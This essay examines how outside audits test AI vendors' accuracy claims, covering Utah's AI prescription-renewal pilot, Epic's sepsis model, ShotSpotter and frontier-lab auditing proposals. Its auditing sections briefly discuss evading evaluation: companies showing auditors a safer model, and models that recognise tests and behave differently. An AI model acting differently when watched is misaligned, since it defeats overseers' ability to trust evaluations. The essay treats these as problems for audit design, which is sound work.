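Press accounts describe a stricter first phase than the agreement does. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, but the agreement specifies the first 250 patients overall. The difference is large because 250 patients spread over 190 medicines is little more than one per medicine. If five of them took blood thinners and doctors approved all five renewals, the failure rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 45%. If doctors reviewed 250 blood thinner renewals and approved them all, the rate could be no higher than about 1.2% by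 the same calculation. Even then, a rarely used drug in that class might not appear among the 250.

The agreement lists what Doctronic has to measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no rate the system must reach. Officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's letter *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (April 2026) that "consistent safety" was necessary before phase 2 could begin. If nobody has written down what that means, officials will have to decide whether a result is good enough after seeing it, while the company waits to expand.

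In phase 3, a doctor who samples 10% of renewals will miss nine out of ten bad ones. The system's own escalation rules, pharmacists and patients would have to catch those.

### Did doctors agree 85%, 91% or 97% of the time?

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

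For every 1,000 requests, the numbers work out roughly as follows:

- The AI recommended 720 renewals and referred 280 requests to a doctor.
- The first doctor approved 655 of the 720 and queried 65.
- The second doctor approved 43 of those 65, which brought the total to 698, or 97% of 720.
- Neither doctor approved the remaining 22.

This procedure could only raise the approval rate, because the second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had queried. If second reviewers are about as strict as first reviewers, they would have queried about 43 of the 655 approved renewals. Both doctors would then have approved about 612 of the 720, or 85%. The approval rate would therefore be 97%, 91% or 85%, depending on whether a renewal needs approval from either doctor, the first doctor alone or both.

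A query doesn't mean the AI was wrong, since the missing laboratory result might have been normal. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, notes that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The figures above are consistent with that. Two equally strict doctors would agree about 88% of the time (85% where both approve and 3% where both query), compared with 91% for a doctor and the AI. Much of the disagreement may therefore reflect ordinary differences between doctors.

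One weakness is that the doctors were Doctronic's own physicians and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a recent fall, or couldn't access a blood test, both doctors could approve the same mistake. They were also reviewing a recommendation rather than deciding independently, which tends to produce more agreement.

The AI's referrals to a doctor look cautious, since doctors agreed with 69% of them and considered the other 31% unnecessary. State officials wrote in their data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, that they welcomed overcaution in a new system and were in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would make it more convenient, but the earlier reviews would then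 have covered a more cautious system than the one in use.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on April 20 to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. Its main medical argument was that each renewal requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and drug interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

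The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It replied that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal in phase 1, that several medical professionals had vetted the program before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) pointed out that the department didn't give those professionals' overall conclusions.

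I think the reply answered the demand for immediate suspension well, since a doctor had to approve each renewal. But the board was mostly worried about what would happen once that approval ended. Safe results in phase 1 are evidence about the AI and a doctor working together, so they can't show how many harmful renewals the AI would issue alone. The useful figure for that is how often doctors stopped a renewal that would have hurt someone.

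About three months into the pilot, Utah reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. The state's status page, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that Doctronic had analysed the disagreements between its system and doctors and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk." Doctronic did the rating itself, though with a published method. The page also mentions an outside report that found potential weaknesses if users tried to manipulate the system. Officials judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

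The criticism led the state to change the pilot. In a May memo, the state proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also proposed questions about bleeding before any renewal of certain blood thinners, and a recent blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. The blood test proposal is hard to reconcile with the memo's statement that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. By November the state had dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

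The state's best argument is based on what patients would get without the AI. In its memo, the state says that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's permission. It also cites estimates that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider, and that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with around 125,000 US deaths a year. If that is the realistic alternative, the AI doesn't have to match a careful doctor with complete records. But nobody has measured how it compares with ordinary renewals. The state could find out by giving outside doctors a mix of AI and ordinary renewals, unlabeled and with full medical records, and asking which were unsafe.

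### The figures through September

Journalists later obtained the data Doctronic had reported to the state for January to September. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a physician's account of their findings, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests (at most 26%). In the five-month data, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The two percentages probably have different denominators. Many requests may have ended before the AI reached a medical decision, for example because it couldn't verify the prescription, and the 72% may leave out those requests.

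Both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI in 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. Out of 600 completed renewals, that would be 2.2%, with a 95% upper bound of about 3.4%. The true rate could be higher or lower, depending on how many renewals the doctors reviewed.

Doctronic continues to cite 97% agreement and no adverse events. A record of 600 renewals without an adverse event would put the rate below 0.5%, but only if someone would have noticed every event, which is doubtful. Doctronic's agreement requires it to report harm of which it "becomes aware," and a patient who has a bleed two months after a renewal may never connect the two or tell the company. The record is also far too small to support Oskowitz's claim, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor."

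The state has begun its own check of the company's data, using ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. It has also made the reviews of later pilots more independent. HealthDay reports that Nolla Health, whose AI began prescribing acne creams and gels in October, met the medical board before its launch, and that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Doctors will review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 afterwards. Even if they find no errors in all 500, the true error rate could still be up to 0.6%, which is easier to accept for a cream that may cause redness than for a blood thinner.

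### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, built a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk so that staff can act before the condition is obvious. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although Epic had published little about how well it worked.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic's own documents reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study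 found 0.63.

At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the results were as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. It also caught few sepsis cases that doctors had overlooked, which could still have made it useful to a hospital. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis got an alert without also getting prompt antibiotics.

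Most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures seems to come from timing. Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before sepsis began, since a later warning is of little use. When they included scores from up to three hours after it began, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then doctors have often ordered tests and antibiotics, and the model used such orders as inputs, so it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

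Kamran and colleagues (2024) confirmed this at the same hospital in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The last figure is barely better than guessing, and it covers the period when doctors would have learned the most from a warning.

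Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it and that the 2021 study had not done so. Tuning the alert threshold would change the numbers of alerts and missed cases but not the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Retraining the model on a hospital's own patients could change the AUC. In 2022 Epic introduced a new version that relies less on antibiotic orders, and it advises hospitals to train this version on their own data. The Michigan results don't apply to that version. A good result at one hospital also wouldn't fully apply to another, because retraining gives each hospital a different model.

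### ShotSpotter's 97%

ShotSpotter uses a network of microphones to detect gunfire in city neighbourhoods. Software works out where a bang came from, and if a human reviewer decides it was a gunshot, the company alerts the police. The company, now called SoundThinking, has long advertised 97% accuracy. It paid a consultancy, Edgeworth Analytics, to check the figure, and Edgeworth confirmed it in 2021.

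The company's accuracy rate depends on reports from its customers. Police departments tell the company when an alert was wrong or when the system missed a shooting, and the company counts every other alert as correct, even if officers found an empty street and left without filing a complaint. Edgeworth checked the company's arithmetic on these reports, but had no separate record of which sounds were gunshots.

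City auditors counted something else, namely how often the police found evidence of a shooting or a gun crime. Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, and found that officers had recorded evidence of a gun-related offence in 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. In New York, the city comptroller's 2024 audit looked at eight months in 2022 and 2023 and found that the police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings. The results for June 2023 show how far apart the two methods can be:

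| What the police concluded | Alerts | Counted as an error by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | No |
| Could not confirm a shooting | 771 | No |
| Unfounded | 47 | Yes |

The system was right 95% of the time (893 of 940 alerts) if only the unfounded alerts count as errors, but 13% of the time if only the confirmed shootings count as successes. The true rate depends almost entirely on how many of the 771 unresolved alerts were real shootings.

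SoundThinking argues, fairly, that an unconfirmed alert may still have been a gunshot. A shooter can miss, pick up the spent casings and leave before the police arrive, or use a revolver, which doesn't eject casings. The auditors' figures therefore don't measure the system's accuracy either. But they do measure how often an alert leads officers to something they can act on, which matters more to a city deciding whether to renew the contract. To measure accuracy, a city could fire test shots and set off fireworks at times unknown to the company's reviewers, then count the right and wrong alerts.

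### Regulators' actions over accuracy claims

Regulators have also challenged accuracy figures as deceptive advertising. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53%. Tossing a coin would score about 50%.

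The FTC's explanation was that the tool's training did not match its advertised use. Workado had said that it built the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing. Student essays and product descriptions differ enough that success with one is weak evidence of success with the other. The settlement, which became final in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence.

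Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that the AI made up. At least four large Texas hospitals had given the company patient data. The Texas attorney general investigated and found the advertised rate likely to be inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but in a September 2024 settlement it agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates such figures.

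The attorney general did not publish a competing rate, so nobody outside knows how large the error was, if there was one. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000. If a clinician needed five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A company could use another model as the grader, but would then have to show that the grader misses almost no severe hallucinations. A hospital shown a rate this low should first ask how many summaries people checked.

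### A figure that held up

Outside checks sometimes confirm what the vendor reported. Lunit, a South Korean company, makes software that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. *Changes in cancer detection and false-positive recall in mammography using artificial intelligence* (2020), by researchers from the company and several hospitals, reported an AUC of 0.959.

Salim, Wåhlin and colleagues then compared Lunit's software with two rival products in *External Evaluation of 3 Commercial Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Independent Assessment of Screening Mammograms* (2020). They used mammograms from 8,805 Swedish women, 739 of whom had cancer. Lunit's AUC was 0.956, almost the same as the company had reported. The other two products scored 0.922 and 0.920. When its threshold was set to produce as many false alarms as the radiologists who had first read the images, Lunit's product found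 81.9% of the cancers, compared with 77.4% for those radiologists.

In a later trial, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) tested the software in daily use at a Stockholm hospital, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Among 55,581 women, one radiologist and the AI together detected 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists, so the software could replace one radiologist without missing more cancers overall.

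Lunit's figure had advantages over the others. The company had tested its software on images from South Korea, the United States and Britain, so moving to a fourth country was a smaller change than moving from urgent care to renewals. Lunit and the outside evaluators also measured the same thing, and could check it against biopsies and later diagnoses instead of complaints or a doctor's opinion of the AI's answer. Even so, the AUC in Lunit's own study ranged from 0.970 for South Korean images to 0.938 for British ones, and a hospital with different equipment or patients would still need to test the software locally.

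### Claimed and independent figures

| Product | Vendor's figure | Outside figure | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 99.2% of treatment plans matched clinicians' | None yet for renewals (the company's own doctors approved 91% at first review) | The 99.2% comes from urgent care, where the task and the information differ |
| Epic's sepsis model, first version | AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 | Outsiders counted only the scores from before sepsis began |
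| ShotSpotter | 97% accuracy | Evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of Chicago alerts; 8% to 20% of New York alerts confirmed as shootings | The company counts an alert as correct unless a customer complains, while auditors counted only what the police could confirm |
| Workado's AI detector | 98% accuracy | 53% on general-purpose text | The FTC alleged that the model was trained only for academic writing |
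| Pieces Technologies | Severe hallucinations in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries | None published | The Texas attorney general found the figure likely to be inaccurate |
| Lunit's mammography software | AUC of 0.959 | 0.956 | Almost no gap: both sides measured the same outcome in similar patients |

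## What does an independent audit need to see?

An outside test measures how well a product works, while an audit checks whether a company's claim about the product is true. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model used their own patients' records, so they didn't need Epic's files. But if the customer-service vendor says that its agent passed 10,000 tests, an auditor needs to know how the vendor chose those tests and how many others it left out. The vendor doesn't publish that information, and an auditor can't learn it by chatting with the agent.

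Access alone isn't enough. Edgeworth had ShotSpotter's customer reports and correctly confirmed the 97% figure, but the reports were a poor measure of accuracy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that auditors both verify a company's specific claims and evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards.

### Records behind a test count or production claim

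| What the auditor should obtain | What it helps the auditor find out |
|---|---|
| The full test log, including discarded runs | Whether the vendor repeated the tests until it got a good result |
| The method of choosing cases | Whether the tests resemble real use, and how many are variants of one template |
| The grader's error rates | How many failures the vendor counted as passes |
| The exact version and settings | Whether shoppers use the agent that the vendor tested |
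| Incident records | Whether "no serious incident" means that none happened or that nobody logged one |
| The count of uses | Whether the vendor divided its failures by the right number |

Discarded runs can make a clean result almost meaningless. If the agent fails in 0.3% of conversations, a run of 1,000 tests has only a 5% chance of being clean, meaning it has no failures. But if the vendor does ten such runs and reports only the best one, it has a 40% chance of reporting a clean result. The full log of all 10,000 tests would probably contain about 30 failures.

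A vendor may have a legitimate reason to discard a test run, such as a crash in the simulated payments system. The auditor needs the reason for each discarded run, and should check whether the vendor set the rule for discarding runs before seeing the results. Even a rule that seems harmless, such as leaving out any test in which the payments system times out, could hide failures, because a time-out may be when the agent promises a refund and never issues it. To check that the log is complete, the auditor can compare it with the bill from the company that supplies the language model. A bill for 100,000 test conversations would be hard to reconcile with a log of 10,000.

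Rereading a sample of the results is a weak check on the grader. If the auditor rereads 500 of the 10,000 passes and finds no mistakes, up to 0.6% of the passes, or about 60 conversations, could still be wrong. The auditor could test the grader better by writing 300 conversations in which the agent clearly fails and mixing them in with the rest. If the grader flags all 300, it probably misses no more than 1% of failures like those, and the vendor's bound of 0.03% hardly changes. This works only if the planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones.

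Incident records need a second source. Suppose the vendor has logged 40 privacy complaints, the retailers have received 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The vendor's log contains half of the complaints the retailers received. If it contains half of all complaints, the true total is about 80. This estimate is probably too low, because a serious complaint is more likely than a minor one to reach both lists.

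### The tested configuration

A dispute over the 2026 US midterm elections shows why the settings matter. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers about how and when to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

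Anthropic replied that the researchers had run part of the test through its application programming interface (API), which lets other software send questions to Claude, so some key safeguards may have been inactive. This is plausible. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) lists one such safeguard, a banner that directs users to TurboVote, a voting guide. Anthropic also planned to add official voting information to Claude's answers later in October (Financial Express, *Claude will answer 'Where do I vote?' and deliver election results*, 2026). Tests in early and late October may therefore have covered different products, even within Anthropic's own app.

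The nonprofit says it compared Claude's answers through the API and the web interface and found them comparable. That is a good reply if the comparison included everything a voter would see, but a comparison of only the answers' text would have missed a banner next to a wrong deadline. Voters might not follow such a banner, and Prem and Kshirsagar didn't test how well the companies' safeguards work.

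Meta and Google made this objection in 2024, after researchers tested chatbots on election questions. Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says* reports that Meta called the findings "meaningless" because they came from a developer model, and that Google pointed out the researchers hadn't used its consumer app. An auditor could settle such a dispute by asking the same questions through the API and the consumer app on the same days, with the company confirming which safeguards were on. The API result matters to a news site that builds a voting guide on Claude, and the app result matters to someone who asks Claude directly.

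To estimate how many people got wrong answers, an auditor needs to know how many people asked, as well as the correct error rate. Financial Express reports that Anthropic examined 250,000 US conversations from late September and found that 0.51% were about elections and voting. An auditor would also need the total number of conversations and the share in which people asked how to vote.

### Four levels of assurance

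Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to mean that outsiders thoroughly check a developer's claims and practices, with "deep, secure access to non-public information." They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

Some argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can be misleading about the rest. For example, the public chatbot may be well controlled while employees use an internal version with wider permissions. The company may also change a filter, a tool or the instructions a week after the audit without changing the model.

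Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much an auditor sees and how far others can rely on the conclusion.

| Level and rough cost | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: $300,000–$600,000 for a few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
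| AAL-2, moderate: $1 million or more over several months | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; incident information; staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high: several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision over several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
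| AAL-4, very high: several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

The costs are loose estimates. For a test-count claim, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so they could easily miss runs the company discarded. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence.

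As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access ordinary users have. Brundage and colleagues count the nonprofit evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be practical by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in early and late 2027 if developers and funders invested quickly.

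The confidence in each level is a judgement rather than a measured success rate. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Planting known faults and seeing whether auditors find them would be a stricter test, since two auditors can agree and both be wrong. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, which would gain business if audits became standard.

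### Companies that behave well only for the auditor

In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and fully turn on their pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have revealed the discrepancy, which researchers found by measuring emissions on the road. An AI company could do something similar by giving the auditor a more cautious model or stricter filters than its customers get.

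To check that the audited model is the one deployed, Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing the two models' statistical signatures at AAL-2. For example, the auditor could ask each model 200 times to name a colour. If 60% of the audited model's answers are "blue" and only 30% of the public model's are, the difference is far too large to be chance. The auditor should query the public model from accounts that the company can't recognise, because the company could otherwise route those queries to the audited model.

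Brundage and colleagues also want secure test environments in which the company can't watch or influence the tests, and a promise not to train on the test material. Monitoring after the audit would detect later changes. AAL-4 adds surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, on the assumption that a well-funded company is actively trying to cheat. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

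The auditor also has to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real conversations, because a model with a matching signature could still recognise when it is being tested.

### What the law requires

Current laws give outside evaluators a much smaller role than Brundage and colleagues propose.

| Rule | Duty on outside evaluation |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and report serious incidents, but can do the testing themselves. The European Commission can also evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do so. |
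| EU code of practice | Companies that sign this voluntary code agree to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar in safety to one already assessed and for cases where they can't find anyone qualified. |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, for each new frontier model, how far third parties were involved. |
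| New York's RAISE Act | It follows California's law closely and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. |

SB 53 requires disclosure but not an audit, so a company could comply by reporting that no third party took part. Brundage and colleagues also find that neither state law covers emotional dependence on AI and similar social harms, and that the EU code covers them only partly. An audit limited to the state laws could therefore have left out GPT-4o's flattery.

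Another difficulty is that companies write many of the standards themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its safety policy. An auditor who checked only the SB 53 framework might be checking the weaker set of commitments.

The newest commitments are voluntary. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord in September 2026. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the White House said after a meeting on December 3 that the companies had promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The commitments Sputnik quotes don't specify what the auditor may see or publish. Mandatory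 audits may follow, since California and dozens of countries want them, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

### Evaluators inside the labs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that leading AI companies give teams of outside evaluators lasting access similar to employees'. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company follows its own safety practices, and help assess models during and after training. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made such embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. The others were risk assessments, testing and auditing, and two kinds of limit on the speed of development.

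Anthropic has voluntarily started giving outside evaluators access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can say so publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

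These are strong terms for an auditor, but critics doubt METR's independence and power. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that the two are too close socially. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. This disclosure helps readers judge METR's findings, but the conflict of interest remains.

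Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. A law could make their access permanent, which would address Gyges's point about authority, but it wouldn't by itself supply more people.

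OpenAI made a similar promise in September and signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse model internals.

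In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but says the access is "nothing like employee level." The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff, and none of them is assigned to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to.

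Under one of its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the team had dropped two bad runs from a test count, Apollo would have to find the runs or ask OpenAI to confirm them before reporting them. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not the engineer's account.

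Mowshowitz's broader concern about the November proposal is that a company could game its risk reports, and that tests and audits achieve little unless a bad result has consequences. Amodei's answer is that authorities should be able to block a release that poses unacceptable risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. The same article mentions an opposing concern that tighter rules could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over standards.

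### Certificates and insurance

A smaller company may offer a certificate instead of an audit report. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, developed AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that links certification to insurance. Brundage and colleagues cite the startup's work as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models.

Suppose the customer-service vendor gets such a certificate and advertises that its agent "went through 5,000 simulated attacks." That wording omits how many attacks succeeded. Even if none did, they may be 200 variants each of 25 methods, which could amount to only about 25 independent results. Another method of the same kind could then still have an 11% chance of working. The attacks also provide little evidence about accidental failures, such as disclosing an address to a shopper who typed the wrong order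 number.

Unlike a certifier, an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk, and its price implies a rough estimate of that risk. If an insurer charges $20,000 a year to cover losses of up to $1 million, it presumably expects to pay out less than $20,000 a year on average, which would put the chance of a full payout below 2%. But insurers have few past claims to base such prices on.

An insurer also cares only about losses it would have to pay. If a failure did $50 million of harm, the policy would pay at most $1 million. If nobody noticed that an address had been disclosed, nobody would file a claim. Some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether. A buyer should therefore ask for the policy's limit and exclusions as well as the certificate. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for the ordinary risks of using AI than for the much more uncertain risks of developing frontier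 models.

### Who pays the auditor?

Companies usually choose their own evaluators and sometimes pay them. Payment shouldn't depend on the findings, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still fear losing future work or access after an unfavourable report. Financial auditing had this problem at Enron and Wirecard, where auditors missed major frauds.

One safeguard is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from a single client. Financial rules often set the threshold for concern at 10% or 15%. That would be hard to apply in frontier AI, which has only a handful of possible clients, so Brundage and colleagues consider a higher limit or having auditors take work outside the frontier industry. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to fund the audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*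 (2026) proposes a central body to handle accreditation and funding. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could inspect audits and withdraw accreditation, like the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

### Trade secrets and user privacy

AI companies have reason to worry about trade secrets, since an evaluator may also work for a competitor. Anthropic gives this as its reason for generally withholding model architecture from METR. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to potential buyers, using secure rooms and staff who take no part in related business decisions. The objection is also weaker for test counts, because an auditor can check most of a test log, the grader and the selection of cases without learning how the company built its model.

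Privacy is a harder problem for production claims because the evidence is users' conversations. METR's access excludes customer data, which limits how far it can check a claim about what happened to customers. A company could run the auditor's grader on its own computers and release only the counts. The auditor couldn't read the conversations that the grader misjudged, so planting known failures would become more important. An audit could also use conversations from people who have agreed to share them, as OpenAI did in its replay study, though those users may differ from the rest. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' data during an evaluation, but only on small systems outside production.

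### The shortage of auditors

There are so few trusted evaluators that ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers to "METR's monopoly on trust." METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the December deadline could increase demand further. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme, extra training for academic researchers, and audits in which a lead firm hires specialists. They also propose limited legal protection for auditors, who might otherwise refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear that a company would sue them over an unwelcome finding.

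Automation would help with routine checks, but audits go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors who examined the customer-service agent in March would need to repeat at least part of the audit when the vendor switched models in May.

Auditing the vendor would cost much less than auditing a frontier company, because the vendor has one main product and a modest number of records. But the vendor builds on another company's model, and Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a business is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too.

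## What evidence together can support a reliability claim?

An audit can confirm that the vendor ran 10,000 tests and that the agent passed them all, but the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. To support a lower figure, the vendor needs other evidence, such as the agent's design, its engineers' analysis, and the agent's performance in use.

Industries with very strict safety requirements support reliability claims in different ways. Western aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test for a rate that low, so for software they accept evidence that the developers followed prescribed practices, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of careful development and independent checks,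 including statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues find the nuclear approach more realistic, but it doesn't settle how much testing a careful design can replace.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics can answer that question in principle. An assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate based on everything known before the test. After the test, the assessor gives more weight to the rates that make the results likely and less to the others.

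A full prior requires an opinion about every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. The details can decide the answer when the data contain no failures, though they hardly matter when there are many. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one modest belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the design meets its target". The calculation then uses the prior that fits this belief and is least favourable to the claim.

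*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied this to the driverless-car problem that Kalra and Paddock studied. Suppose a company designs a car to be 100 times as safe as human drivers, whose fatality rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Before any road test, its engineers are 90% confident that they succeeded. The company wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

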